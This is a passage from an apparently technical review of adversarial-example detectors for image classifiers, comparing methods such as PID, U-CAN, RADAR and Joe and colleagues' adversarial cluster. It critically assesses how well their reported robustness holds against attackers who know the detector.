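A detector's success against one attack also does not reliably predict its success against another. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares five detectors on 13 kinds of altered image. One of the older detectors caught 95.3% of PGD examples but only 50.6% of AutoAttack examples. Another caught 86.5% of AutoAttack examples but only 69.9% of PGD examples. The paper's own detector caught between 96% and 98% of the examples from each of PGD, AutoAttack and C&W. All five detectors performed poorly on images altered by Gaussian blur.

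### Traces that the attack has no reason to remove

An unaware attacker tries to raise a loss that does not depend on the detector. The search therefore has no penalty for changes that fool the classifier but also make the image statistically odd.

In a patch of clear sky, for example, neighbouring pixels may differ by only one or two steps out of 255. With a budget of 8, the fast gradient sign method moves every colour value up or down by 8, so two neighbours that move in opposite directions end up about 16 steps apart. A person may not notice, but the image now contains far more fine detail than a real sky would. This helps to explain why measurements of spatial frequency had the most influence on FeatureLens's decisions.

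The attack also leaves traces inside the classifier. Fidel and colleagues show an altered photograph of a car that the classifier labels "cat". The contributions of the classifier's units mix some of the patterns typical of cars with some typical of cats. They suggest that the surviving car patterns come from robust features and the missing ones from non-robust features, though they call this speculation. Roth and colleagues likewise say their test exploits anomalies that appear particularly when an attack chooses the best change within a distance limit.

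Some of these traces seem to come from the attack method, whatever classifier it targets. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to estimate the change in an altered image, so that they could detect and subtract it. The colour values of two changes made by the same method, even against different classifiers, were more alike than those of two changes made by different methods.

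Dong and colleagues say their experiments confirm that adversarial changes are non-robust features. Their evidence does not settle this, because a detector could recognise the typical noise of PGD without responding to the features that make the classifier label a frog as a truck. Such a detector would miss an attack that changed the same features with less typical noise.

Metzen and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their detector's success. An attacker can usually choose among many changes that fool the classifier. A small detector can learn to recognise these changes only if the attack chooses them consistently, as the tested attacks evidently did. They suggested that a future attack could choose more randomly to make its changes harder to detect.

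### What a high detection rate supports

These tests provide good evidence that a detector can reject known attacks that nobody has adapted to it. Such a detector is useful against someone who downloads a standard attack and runs it on a copy of the classifier. In the better cross-attack results, detectors also reject some attacks that they were not trained on.

An attack can be new to the detector and still not take the detector into account. C&W and PGD search in different ways, but neither is designed to produce an image that the detector will accept as ordinary. Adding more such attacks makes a test more varied, but it does not show how well the detector works against an attacker who is trying to get past it.

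A test in which the attacker does not know of the detector cannot show that the detector rejects every adversarial example. Such a test typically tries one altered version of each photograph per attack. If the detector rejects 990 out of 1,000 PGD examples, it will probably reject about 99% of further examples made in the same way. The result is very little evidence about the other altered versions of those photographs, because an attacker can choose among them differently from PGD.

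In the worked model, the detector based on other weak features failed once the attacker took it into account. Metzen and colleagues found something similar in a real network, where an attack aimed at both the classifier and their original detector reduced the detector's accuracy to near chance.

### The missing direct test

None of these results shows whether detectors respond to non-robust features or only to the noise that comes with them. The relabelled datasets of Ilyas and colleagues, in which each photograph carries a small change towards its new label, would allow a direct test. No published study appears to have run a detector on these datasets.

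*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) comes close to such a test. It studies training sets whose owners have added faint patterns to the images to stop others from learning anything useful from them. Its detector trains a very simple network on the whole set and flags the set if the network's accuracy exceeds 70%. A linear network reached 46.53% on ordinary CIFAR-10. On a version with a random pattern of up to 8/255 for each class, a linear network correctly labelled 49,963 of 50,000 images.

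However, the test is applied to entire datasets. Also, unlike the patterns in the relabelled datasets, the added patterns are useless for recognising real photographs. Classifiers trained on datasets with the added patterns labelled only about 10% to 15% of ordinary images correctly.

A direct test could start with a detector that rejects 5% of ordinary photographs, and give it three sets of altered ones made with the same budget:

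1. examples from a standard attack on an ordinary network, as in the relabelled datasets, which contain useful non-robust features;
2. examples from Nakkiran's attack, which fool one network but teach a new one nothing useful;
3. examples from the same standard attack on an adversarially trained network, whose changes carry much less useful non-robust information.

The budgets must match because larger changes are easier to detect. Rejecting most of the first set would prove little on its own, since detectors usually train on that kind of attack. Comparing rejection rates across the sets is more informative. If the detector rejected all three at similar rates, it would probably be responding to traces of the search. If it rejected the second set much more often than the first, that would support the earlier inference that feature-based examples are harder to catch.

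The result might also depend on how the detector works. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* proposes a detector that predicts one label from robust features and another from non-robust features, and rejects the image if the labels differ. If the separation works, this detector should reject most of the first set, where the faint patterns conflict with the visible ones. It might do worse on the second set, where the change may not alter either prediction.

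A further test would train one classifier only on the images from the first set that the detector had accepted, keeping their new labels, and another on an equally large random sample of the whole set. If both did equally well on ordinary photographs, the images the detector accepted would still contain the useful non-robust features. If the first did much worse, the detector would have rejected the images that carried those features most strongly. The fixed-target version would suit this experiment better, because a classifier that relied on visible features there would tend to choose the wrong class for ordinary photographs. The detector would also have to accept enough images to train on, and one that catches 99% of standard attacks would leave only about 500 of the 50,000.

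## Tests of detectors that consult a second model

A second classifier that relies on different features can act as a detector. The two models should usually give the same label to ordinary images and different labels to adversarial examples made for the primary classifier. Training the detector requires no adversarial examples, so the method doesn't depend on the traces that a particular attack leaves.

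Whether one input can fool both the classifier and the second model depends on how much their features overlap. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a thought experiment in which two models learn from independent subsets of the input features. An adversarial example made for one would not fool the other, but an example made for a model that uses all the features should fool both. Two networks that learn from the same photographs probably share some features but not all.

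### The Prediction Inconsistency Detector

In *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2025) first compared four candidates for the second model. Their primary classifier was VGG19, a convolutional network, which builds its features from small groups of neighbouring pixels. They collected CIFAR-10 images that VGG19 mislabelled "aeroplane" after PGD altered them with a budget of 8/255, and measured each candidate's confidence in that label.

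An ordinarily trained ResNet34, which is also convolutional, assigned high confidence to the wrong label too, as one would expect of a network with similar non-robust features. The other three candidates assigned that label low confidence: an adversarially trained ResNet34; a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other; and CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions. On ordinary photographs of aeroplanes, all four assigned high confidence to the correct label, though CLIP's was slightly lower.

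The Prediction Inconsistency Detector (PID) turns this difference into a score:

1. The primary classifier f gives the image x a label y.
2. The second model g computes its own confidence in that label, g_y(x), which lies between 0 and 1.
3. The detector rejects the image if 1 − g_y(x) is above a threshold.

Suppose the classifier labels an altered image of a frog "truck" and the second model has 2% confidence in "truck". The score is 0.98, so the detector would reject the image at almost any threshold. But an image can pass even if the second model prefers "frog". If the second model had 40% confidence in "truck" and 60% in "frog", the score would be 0.6, which a lenient threshold would allow.

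For the main tests, Han and colleagues used a large ViT as the second model. The classifiers were VGG19 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each tested with ordinary and with adversarial training. The ten attack settings included PGD, C&W and AutoAttack, as well as attacks that use only the classifier's scores or labels and one transfer attack.

| Dataset and training of the classifier | Average AUC, ten unaware attacks | AUC, unaware PGD at 8/255 | AUC, informed attack at 8/255 |
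|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 99.29% | 98.54% | 58.13% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 99.30% | 99.68% | 87.19% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 98.31% | 98.54% | 79.28% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 96.81% | 96.17% | 86.00% |

Many detectors work worse on adversarially trained classifiers. One of the older methods in the comparison cleans the image with a diffusion model and checks whether the classifier's output changes. Its average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 94.59% for the ordinary classifier and 71.26% for the adversarially trained one. Han and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes a classifier less confident, so its output changes less noticeably.

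PID avoids this problem because it uses only the classifier's label. When Han and colleagues compared the two models' full lists of confidences instead, the average AUC for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 99.30% to 78.94%. Two models may both choose "frog" but produce very different lists if one assigns it 99% confidence and the other 55%.

On CIFAR-10, PID scored lowest against the transfer attack, with 97.02% for the ordinary classifier and 94.90% for the adversarially trained one. An attack designed to transfer is more likely to change features that the classifier shares with other models, including the ViT. The 94.90% figure is based on only about 260 images, because the attack fooled the adversarially trained classifier on just 3.48% of the images it tried.

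To simulate an informed attacker, Han and colleagues searched for a change δ that pushes both models towards the same wrong label t:

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) + λ · L(g(x + δ), t), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

Setting λ to 1 gave both models equal weight. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUC fell to 58.13%, not far above chance. The ViT had resisted most examples made for VGG19 alone, but it evidently had its own weaknesses, and the attacker could exploit both models' weaknesses within one perturbation budget. In the worked model, the detector that used other weak features failed in the same way.

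PID did better with an adversarially trained classifier, which is harder to push towards the attacker's label. But the AUC of 87.19% came from one search with one weighting, and a better search could lower it. The AUC also doesn't measure how often the attacker would succeed at a practical threshold. Han and colleagues consider this attacker idealised, since he knows both models completely while PID uses only the classifier's output.

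### Disagreement on ordinary images

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests used only images that the primary classifier labelled correctly before the attack. This makes sense for measuring attacks, but it leaves out ordinary images on which the models disagree because the classifier is wrong. The adversarially trained VGG19 correctly labels 74.19% of the unattacked CIFAR-10 test images and the ViT 98.35%, so their labels must differ on at least 24.16% of them.

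The same arithmetic gives limits for a simple detector that rejects an image whenever the two labels differ. The last column below is the second model's error rate, which is the largest possible share of ordinary images on which the detector would reject a correct answer.

| Classifier (accuracy) | Second model (accuracy) | PID's average AUC | Labels differ on at least | Correct answers rejected, at most |
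|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, ordinary training (92.21%) | ViT (98.35%) | 99.29% | 6.14% | 1.65% |
| VGG19, ordinary training (92.21%) | ResNet34, adversarial training (83.44%) | 95.14% | 8.77% | 16.56% |
| VGG19, adversarial training (74.19%) | ViT (98.35%) | 99.30% | 24.16% | 1.65% |
| VGG19, adversarial training (74.19%) | ResNet34, adversarial training (83.44%) | 92.75% | 9.25% | 16.56% |

When the ViT disagrees with the classifier about an ordinary image, the classifier is usually wrong. Rejecting the image then prevents a mistake, although it adds to the false rejection rate. When the adversarially trained ResNet34 is used to check the ordinary VGG19 and the two disagree, the VGG19 is more often right than wrong, and the detector would reject correct answers on at least 8.77% of ordinary images. Raising PID's threshold makes it reject fewer ordinary images but accept more adversarial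 examples.

A second model that is more robust than the classifier can still be a worse detector than an accurate model with no special protection, at least against unaware attackers. Han and colleagues credit the ViT's results to both its accuracy and its unusual architecture. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained convolutional network did better than CLIP as the second model, which they attribute to the network's higher accuracy on ordinary images.

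The size of the change also affected detection, but the direction depended on the second model. For the ordinary VGG19, the AUC of the ViT and CLIP was about one point higher against PGD at 1/255 than at 8/255, which fits the earlier inference that a second model helps most at very small budgets. With the adversarially trained ResNet34 as the second model, AUC was lower at 1/255 (88.18%) than at 8/255 (96.56%). A change of 1/255 fooled VGG19 on only 38.21% of images. These images were probably difficult for VGG19 even before the change, and many may also be difficult for ResNet34, which is wrong on one image in six.

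Li and colleagues' transfer results seemed to support choosing a second model by its training rather than its architecture. The ViT's success suggests that a sufficiently different architecture can also work. But this ViT was pretrained on ImageNet before being trained on CIFAR-10, and it was more accurate than VGG19, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

### Comparing the layers of one classifier

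*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) presents U-CAN, which attaches small auxiliary networks to several layers of the primary classifier instead of running a separate second classifier. The primary classifier's weights stay fixed. A detector can look for inconsistency between layers, because an altered image of a frog may still resemble other frogs in an earlier layer and resemble trucks only in a later one.

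Each auxiliary network condenses a layer's output into a short vector and scales it to length 1, which places the image on a sphere. Every class has a centre on that sphere. Training moves an image towards the centre of its own class and away from the others, using ArcFace, a loss from face recognition. ArcFace replaces the angle θ between the image and the correct centre with θ + m, where m is a fixed margin. This overstates the image's distance from its centre, so training pulls it closer than it otherwise would. The networks are trained only on ordinary images.

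An existing detector then examines the image's position in each layer. Deep neural rejection (DNR) gave the best results. It puts a small classifier on each chosen layer, and another classifier combines their outputs and rejects inconsistent ones.

Mizrahi and colleagues tried U-CAN on CIFAR-10, a collection of mammal photographs and six ImageNet classes. For each dataset, they attacked three networks with PGD, C&W and AutoAttack at 8/255 and 16/255. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of adversarial examples that the detector catches with the share of its rejections that are correct:

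F1 = 2 × caught × correct ÷ (caught + correct).

U-CAN with DNR averaged 90.13%, compared with 78.28% for DNR alone and 88.91% for the best of the other older detectors. A detector that catches 90% of adversarial images and rejects 10% of ordinary ones scores 90% on a test with equal numbers of each. But on the six ImageNet classes with a VGG-16 classifier, the auxiliary networks reduced DNR's score against AutoAttack at 8/255 from 98.0% to 81.5%.

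These scores are optimistic because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each combination of detector, attack, budget, network and dataset. A defender can't do this without knowing the attack in advance. A useless detector can also have a respectable F1 score. If half the images are adversarial, a detector that rejects every image has an F1 of 66.7%, because it catches all the adversarial images and half of its rejections are correct.

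Under the informed attack, which moves an image's internal features towards those of ordinary images from the nearest wrong class, U-CAN's average score fell to 70.0%. In five of the nine combinations of network and dataset, the score was between 66.4% and 67.8%, about what a detector would get by rejecting every image. On an even mix of adversarial and ordinary images, a detector that caught 95% of the adversarial examples but also rejected 76% of the ordinary images would score 70%.

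The other detectors did about as badly or worse against attacks adapted to them, except for one that averaged 71.2%. The figures support Mizrahi and colleagues' conclusion that adding U-CAN to DNR introduces no extra weakness. But they borrowed their attack from work on another layer-based detector, and an attack designed for U-CAN might succeed more often.

U-CAN adds less than 1.2% to the size of the VGG-16 and ViT classifiers and about 25% to ResNet-50, whereas PID needs a complete second network. But U-CAN's auxiliary networks can use only what the classifier's layers compute, so they depend on many of the same non-robust features as the classifier.

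### A patented design with separated features

The chip maker NXP holds US patent 11,501,206 B2 on a detector that separates the features deliberately. Ermans, Doliwa and van Vredendaal (2022), in *Method and Machine Learning System for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, describe these steps:

1. Build one training set that contains only robust features and another that contains only non-robust ones.
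2. Train one model on each set, using the same learning algorithm.
3. Give every new input to both models before the main classifier receives it.
4. Treat the input as adversarial if both models are highly confident but choose different labels. If they choose the same label with similar confidence, pass the input to the main classifier.

Given an altered image of a frog, the robust model should output "frog" and the non-robust model "truck". The main classifier can keep its ordinary training, so the design does not reduce its accuracy on the inputs it receives.

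The patent contains no test results, so the design is only a proposal. Its two rules don't cover an input on which one model is unsure. Ermans and colleagues acknowledge that either model may simply make a mistake, and they let the user adjust the confidence level that triggers an alarm.

Another weakness is that the basic design doesn't use the main classifier's output. An example made with Nakkiran's attack might fool only the main classifier. Both screening models would then classify the image as "frog", and the detector would accept it.

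The closest available test is of the detector in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, which compares the labels from a robust and a non-robust branch of one network. Unlike the patented models, the two branches share their final layers, and the detector rejects an input whenever the labels differ, even if both branches are unsure. For comparison, one version was trained on the robust and non-robust CIFAR-10 datasets that Ilyas and colleagues released.

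This version had a detection rate of 4.9%. When PGD attacked the whole network at 8/255, the robust branch labelled 5.2% of the images correctly and the non-robust branch none. The attack fooled both branches at once, as the thought experiment predicts for an attack on a model that uses all the features. Training on "robust" images had not made the robust branch robust enough for its labels to differ from those of the non-robust branch.

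The 4.9% is probably the share of adversarial examples that the detector caught, though the paper describes it as a result on an even mix of ordinary and adversarial images. The branches correctly labelled 79.9% and 81.9% of ordinary images, so they must have agreed on at least 61.8% of them. That alone would give a score of 30.9% on the mix.

The paper's own training method worked much better. For each adversarial example that fools the network, it trains the robust branch to give the original label and the non-robust branch to give the attacker's. The detection rate was 64.8%, or 68.8% when training also included attacks on each branch separately. The attacks used in the test targeted the network's combined answer and were not designed to keep the branches in agreement, so an attacker who knew about the detector might do better.

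Separating the features also makes the detector reject some ordinary images. In the better version with a larger network, the robust branch classified 88.7% of ordinary images correctly and the non-robust branch 93.7%, so the two branches gave different labels to at least 5% of them.

### Replacing the classifier

If the second model is better than the first, a designer could use it alone. Used alone, PID's ViT correctly labels 98.35% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and rejects none. The ordinary VGG19 with PID accepts and correctly labels at most 92.21%. Adversarial examples made for VGG19 rarely gave the ViT much confidence in the wrong label, so the ViT alone would probably have resisted most of them too.

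The pair is harder for an informed attacker to fool than the ViT alone, because the attacker must make both models favour the same wrong label. On CIFAR-10, this advantage was substantial only when the classifier was adversarially trained, so a robust classifier is a fairer comparison than the ViT. The adversarially trained VGG19 mislabels more than a quarter of unchanged images, which limits the pair's robust accuracy with detection to 74.19% even if PID never fails. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's review does slightly better than that under standard attacks at the same budget, without rejecting any inputs. PID could also be used with that model, but Han and colleagues did not test the combination.

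If the second model is more robust but less accurate, a designer can use its label whenever the two models disagree, instead of rejecting the image. In *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, doing this with the best version raised overall accuracy only from 67.1% to 69.1%.

The case for a second model is stronger when the designer can't replace or retrain the classifier, for example because another company supplies it. PID needs only the classifier's label, and with CLIP as the second model it needs no training images either. This version had an average AUC of about 98.4% on CIFAR-10 against attacks made without knowledge of the detector.

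## Tests in which the attacker knows the detector

A worst-case claim about a detector is false if even one allowed change to an input fools the classifier and passes the detector. Testing the claim requires an attacker who knows the detector and searches for such changes directly. For example, PID's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from near-perfect to close to chance against such an attacker when the classifier had ordinary training.

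Between 2017 and 2021, researchers re-evaluated published detectors against attackers who knew how the detectors worked, and defeated many of the detectors. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten in a single paper. Some designers now run such tests themselves. *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts a detector made for one network to another, includes such a test, as do *USAD* and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*.

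When designers test their own detector, a low attack success ratio can mean either that the detector is strong or that the attacker's search was weak. Vashagh and Razavi-Far point to gradient masking as one common cause of weak searches. The defence produces misleading gradients, so the search fails even though successful changes exist.

### A separate cluster for adversarial examples

Joe and colleagues reasoned that if adversarial examples share non-robust features, a network could learn to group those examples together in its internal representation. This representation is the list of numbers the network computes from an image before choosing a label.

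In an ordinary network, the images of each class form a cluster in this representation. Several older detectors reject an image if it lies too far from the cluster of its predicted class. Joe and colleagues found that adversarial examples can end up inside the wrong cluster. An altered image of a frog may lie as close to the centre of the truck cluster as a real image of a truck does, in which case no distance threshold can separate the two.

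Their remedy is a single network that both classifies and detects. They fix a centre for each class before training. With ten classes, they divide the representation into ten equal blocks of numbers, one per class. Each class's centre has the same constant value throughout its own block and zeros everywhere else. An eleventh centre, for adversarial examples, is all zeros, so it is equally far from the ten class centres.

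The network gives an image the label ŷ of the nearest class centre and rejects the image if

‖H(x) − μ_ŷ‖₂ > τ_ŷ.

Here H(x) is the image's representation, μ_ŷ is the centre of the chosen class, and τ_ŷ is a threshold set so that the detector rejects 1% of that class's ordinary images.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Attack the current network by altering training images within the budget, so that each image's representation moves towards the nearest wrong class. The attack succeeds if the image ends up within that class's threshold, because the network would then accept it with the wrong label.
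2. Label the successful examples "adversarial" and give the failed ones their original labels.
3. Adjust the network so that every image, altered or not, moves closer to the centre for its label.

Failed examples go back to their original class because they haven't reached any other cluster and don't form one of their own. Training on them also makes the representation less sensitive to small changes, much as adversarial training does. If successful examples are rare, they have little influence on a loss averaged over all the images, so Joe and colleagues average the loss on successful examples separately.

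To keep a frog altered towards "truck" out of the truck cluster, the network must either give the faint truck patterns less weight or detect that they conflict with the frog's outline. The experiments do not show which it does. The eleventh cluster also does not prove that adversarial examples already had a property in common, because the training itself groups them there.

### Results at a 1% false rejection rate

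Joe and colleagues tested the network with a 1,000-step version of PGD aimed at both classification and detection. They tried between three and eight step sizes and kept the result that was worst for the defender. For comparison, they turned two adversarially trained classifiers into detectors by rejecting images on which the classifier had low confidence. One classifier was trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues and the other with a variant called TRADES.

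The tests also covered three earlier detectors. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's output before and after filtering the image. LID measures how an image's nearest neighbours are spaced in the network's representation. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from an image's features to a class centre, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies.

The table gives attack success ratios on CIFAR-10 when each detector rejects 1% of ordinary images and the attacker accepts any wrong label. L0 is the number of values the attack changes.

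| Limit on the change | Joe and colleagues | Same, without the adversarial cluster | Mądry and colleagues' method | TRADES | Three earlier detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 0.03 (training budget) | 40% | 55% | 44% | 40% | 100% |
| L∞ 0.06 | 61% | 89% | 80% | 82% | 100% |
| L2 1.0 | 48% | 60% | 67% | 74% | 100% |
| L1 50 | 72% | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| L0 20 | 53% | 60% | 53% | 64% | 52–92% |

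At the budget used in training, about 8/255, the new detector did no better than TRADES and only slightly better than the other adversarially trained classifier. When the attacker aimed for a particular wrong label, the detector did worse than both, with the attacker's success ratio at 19%, compared with 11% and 15%. The detector's advantage appears mainly when the changes are larger or their size is measured in other ways. In the worst case across all the attacks in this comparison, the attacker's success ratio was 72%, compared with 98% or more for the earlier methods.

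The adversarial cluster accounts for much of the gain. Without it, the same network had a worst case of 94%.

The paper's formula divides by the whole data set, but these ratios appear to count only images that the system labelled correctly and accepted before the attack, since some reach 100% for models that label only 83% of ordinary images correctly. If so, the new detector's robust accuracy with detection at the training budget is roughly 0.84 × 0.60, or 50%. The same calculation gives about 49% and 50% for the two adversarially trained classifiers. By Tramèr's theorem, a detector with 50% robust accuracy at about 8/255 implies a classifier with 50% at half that budget. This is well below the 79% that the best classifier had already reached, so the claim is believable.

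At an L∞ budget of 0.06, rejecting 10% of ordinary images instead of 1% reduces the attack success ratio only from 61% to 56%. Most of the successful examples must therefore lie well inside the wrong cluster. The training reduced the overlap between adversarial and ordinary images, but much of it remained.

Joe and colleagues' results also suggest that PGD did not find the worst case. At the same L∞ budget of 0.06 and a 5% false rejection rate, PGD succeeded on 58% of images, while a version that carries momentum from one step to the next succeeded on 68%. The gap between attacks was far larger on MNIST digits, where PGD succeeded on 5% and C&W on 57% with an L2 budget of 2.0 and a 2% false rejection rate. The paper gives a worst case of 51% for MNIST, based on PGD at a 1% false rejection rate. The true figure must be higher, because C&W reached 57% at the 2% rate and a detector that rejects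 fewer images is easier to pass.

### Retraining a detector on attacks against both models

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, leave the classifier unchanged and apply adversarial training to a separate detector. Their method, RADAR, uses a full image network with two outputs, "ordinary" and "adversarial". They tested six designs from the VGG and ResNet families on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 ImageNet classes, with an L∞ budget of 16/255.

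Detectors trained on ordinary images and on PGD examples aimed only at the classifier all had an AUC of 100% against that attack. The same detectors failed almost completely against an attacker who knew the detector. On SVHN and ImageNet, their average AUC rounded to 0%, meaning that the adversarial examples nearly always received less suspicious scores than ordinary images.

The second stage retrains each detector for 20 passes through the data. Half of every batch consists of ordinary images, and the other half of images altered to fool both the classifier and the current detector. In symbols, the method looks for detector weights φ that solve

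min over φ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) + L_det(g_φ(x + δ), adversarial) ].

The first loss is the classifier's, and the second grows as the output of the detector g_φ moves away from "adversarial". A step that raises one loss may lower the other, so Lapid and colleagues use two related published searches designed to handle this conflict, orthogonal PGD and selective PGD. They retrain the detector with orthogonal PGD, changing only the detector's weights, and test it with both searches.

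The table shows averages over the six designs. The informed attack is orthogonal PGD, and the success ratios are measured at a 5% false rejection rate.

| Dataset | AUC before retraining | AUC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13% | 98% | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN | 0% | 99% | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0% | 99% | 98% | 0% |

Selective PGD did little better against the retrained detectors, with an average success ratio of 2% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on the other two datasets. Most retrained detectors also had an AUC of at least 99% when they protected a classifier they were not trained with. Retraining made the detectors slightly worse at detecting ordinary PGD. On ImageNet, the AUC of the ResNet-18 detector fell from 100% to 95%.

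Lapid and colleagues say that RADAR avoids the trade-off between accuracy and robustness because it doesn't modify the classifier, but this doesn't account for the ordinary images that the detector rejects. On CIFAR-10, the classifier labels 94.2% of ordinary images correctly. When the detector rejects 5% of ordinary images, the share that is both accepted and correctly labeled could be as low as 89.2%.

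RADAR also differs from Joe and colleagues' method in labelling every image altered by the search "adversarial", even if the change fooled neither model. The detector may therefore learn to reject harmless changes too. Chen and colleagues criticise measures that count every rejection of an altered image as a success, and such measures would not reveal this problem.

### Reasons to doubt RADAR's near-perfect scores

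RADAR's results are much stronger than Joe and colleagues'. Its VGG-13 system on CIFAR-10 had an ordinary accuracy of 94.2%, a 5% false rejection rate and an attack success ratio that rounds to zero at 16/255, so its robust accuracy with detection would be about 89%. By Tramèr's theorem, that implies a classifier, possibly a very slow one, with about 89% robust accuracy at 8/255, nearly 14 points above the record in Bunzel's review. RADAR may still work as reported, but such a large claim needs an unusually thorough test.

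The published test of RADAR covers only L∞ changes. Its two informed searches are closely related, and one of them was also used in retraining. Joe and colleagues' adversarially trained classifiers looked strong at the training budget but failed almost completely against some other kinds of change, and RADAR could have the same weakness.

Another warning sign is that the attack generally became less successful as the perturbation budget grew. A larger budget also allows every smaller change, so a complete search by an informed attacker could never do worse with one. Yet against one set of retrained detectors, the robust accuracy that Lapid and colleagues report rose from 99.2% at a budget of 0.01 to 99.8% at 8/255 (about 0.031). They take this trend as evidence that the detector recognises larger changes more easily, which would be a reasonable explanation for an attacker who is unaware of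 the detector and makes the largest change allowed.

The search must therefore have missed successful changes at the larger budgets. This matters because success ratios on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet reached 17% at some of the budgets tested. If a detector accepts 17% of altered images at a small budget, an attacker allowed 16/255 can submit the same images.

Lapid and colleagues also plot the attacker's loss during the search. Before retraining, it fell to zero within a few steps. Afterwards, it levelled off at values orders of magnitude higher. They read this as evidence of robustness, but gradient masking could produce the same pattern. Their tests do not include an attack that doesn't use gradients, which would help distinguish robustness from masking.

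### A re-test of three earlier detectors

Some evidence comes from researchers testing detectors they did not design. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares a new detector with LID, the Mahalanobis detector and ACGAN, which uses a network trained to tell real images from generated ones.

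The new detector adapts a method for finding defects in manufactured goods. A "teacher" network, ResNet-18, computes features for each patch of an image. Ten smaller "student" networks learn to reproduce those features, using ordinary images only. The students should imitate the teacher less well on an altered image, and they may also disagree with one another. The detector combines the two signs into a score:

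score = (e − e_μ)/e_σ + (v − v_μ)/v_σ.

Here e is the average squared difference between the students and the teacher, and v measures how much the students differ from one another. The subscripts μ and σ mark the mean and standard deviation of each quantity on ordinary images.

The informed attack used PGD with 20 steps and an L∞ budget of 0.1, which let it change each pixel value by about 25 levels on a 0–255 scale. Rojas tried twelve balances between fooling the classifier and passing the detector, and reported the highest success ratio for each detector. The detectors rejected 10% of ordinary images.

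On MNIST, the attack failed against all four detectors. On SVHN, it succeeded on about 20% of images against Rojas's detector and on nearly all of them against the other three. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it succeeded on a very large share of images against every detector tested, though the ImageNet test did not include ACGAN.

The new detector's results against unaware attackers help explain this difference. On SVHN, its score passed the rejection threshold at changes too small to reduce the classifier's accuracy much. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the score passed the threshold only at changes between 8/255 and 16/255, when the classifier was already making more mistakes. This left a range of changes large enough to fool the classifier but too small for the detector to detect.

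Results against unaware attackers did not predict which detectors would withstand an attacker who knew about them. The Mahalanobis detector did better than Rojas's on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the attacker ignored the detector, but both failed when the attacker took it into account.

The thesis supports Joe and colleagues' finding that LID and the Mahalanobis detector fail on CIFAR-10. It is weaker evidence of how Rojas's own detector would perform on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, because the thesis used a budget more than three times as large.

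Joe and colleagues' attack on LID succeeded on 98% of MNIST digits, while Rojas's did not succeed on any. Joe and colleagues allowed an L∞ change of 0.3 instead of Rojas's 0.1, searched for 1,000 steps instead of 20, and set the false rejection rate at 1% instead of 10%. They also used LID's score by itself, whereas Rojas used a version that combines scores from several layers. Each of these differences could have contributed, so Rojas's thesis does not establish that LID is robust on MNIST.

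### A large gain from an added component

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, and separates the detector's contribution from that of an added component. It reports robust accuracy as 1 minus the joint success rate, which is the share of correctly labelled images for which the attack both causes a wrong label and passes the detector.

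At a 5% false rejection rate, the detector alone had a robust accuracy of 20.7% to 23.4% against an informed attacker. Adding a component the paper calls the ATC raised this to 93.3% to 93.6%. The ranges cover three weightings of the attacker's two goals, with five runs of each.

Such a large gain could mean that the component makes the system much harder to fool, or that the search works badly when the component is present. The paper includes two further checks. The first, orthogonal PGD, doesn't require the attacker to choose a balance between fooling the classifier and passing the detector. The second, an attack without gradients, targets only the classifier's predictions, so it can reveal gradient masking in the classifier but not in the detector's score.

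### Judging a worst-case test

The three main evaluations differ so much in their settings that nobody can rank the detectors by comparing the published success ratios.

| | Joe and colleagues | Lapid and colleagues | Rojas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the main search | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Ways of limiting the change | L∞, L2, L1, L0 | L∞ | L∞ |
| False rejection rate | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Who tested the detectors | The new detector's designers | The new detector's designers | One detector's designer, who also tested three by others |

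A search should continue until extra effort finds no more successes. Joe and colleagues increased the number of steps until their CIFAR-10 results levelled off, at about 800. A credible test also needs several kinds of search, because on MNIST their C&W attack found many successes that PGD had missed.

Step size matters too. Rojas set it to 2.5 times the perturbation budget divided by the number of steps. By that rule, a 100-step search at 16/255 would use steps of about 0.0016. Lapid and colleagues give a step size of 0.03, about 19 times larger and nearly half the budget. Such large steps can skip over changes that would fool both models, which might be one reason their attack did worse at larger budgets.

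Some results can reveal a faulty search even when the right answer is unknown:

- Success should not fall as the perturbation budget grows. Joe and colleagues' results pass this check on CIFAR-10, where success rose from 40% to 61% when they doubled the L∞ budget, but RADAR's fail it.
- With no effective limit on the change, success should approach 100%, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. Joe and colleagues' attack reached 100% on CIFAR-10 when they allowed every value to change by its full range.
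- Attacks that see only the system's output should not beat an attack with full access. None did in Joe and colleagues' tests, which is evidence against gradient masking.

Passing these checks doesn't prove a search is complete. Joe and colleagues' tests passed all three, yet PGD missed most of the successes C&W found on MNIST.

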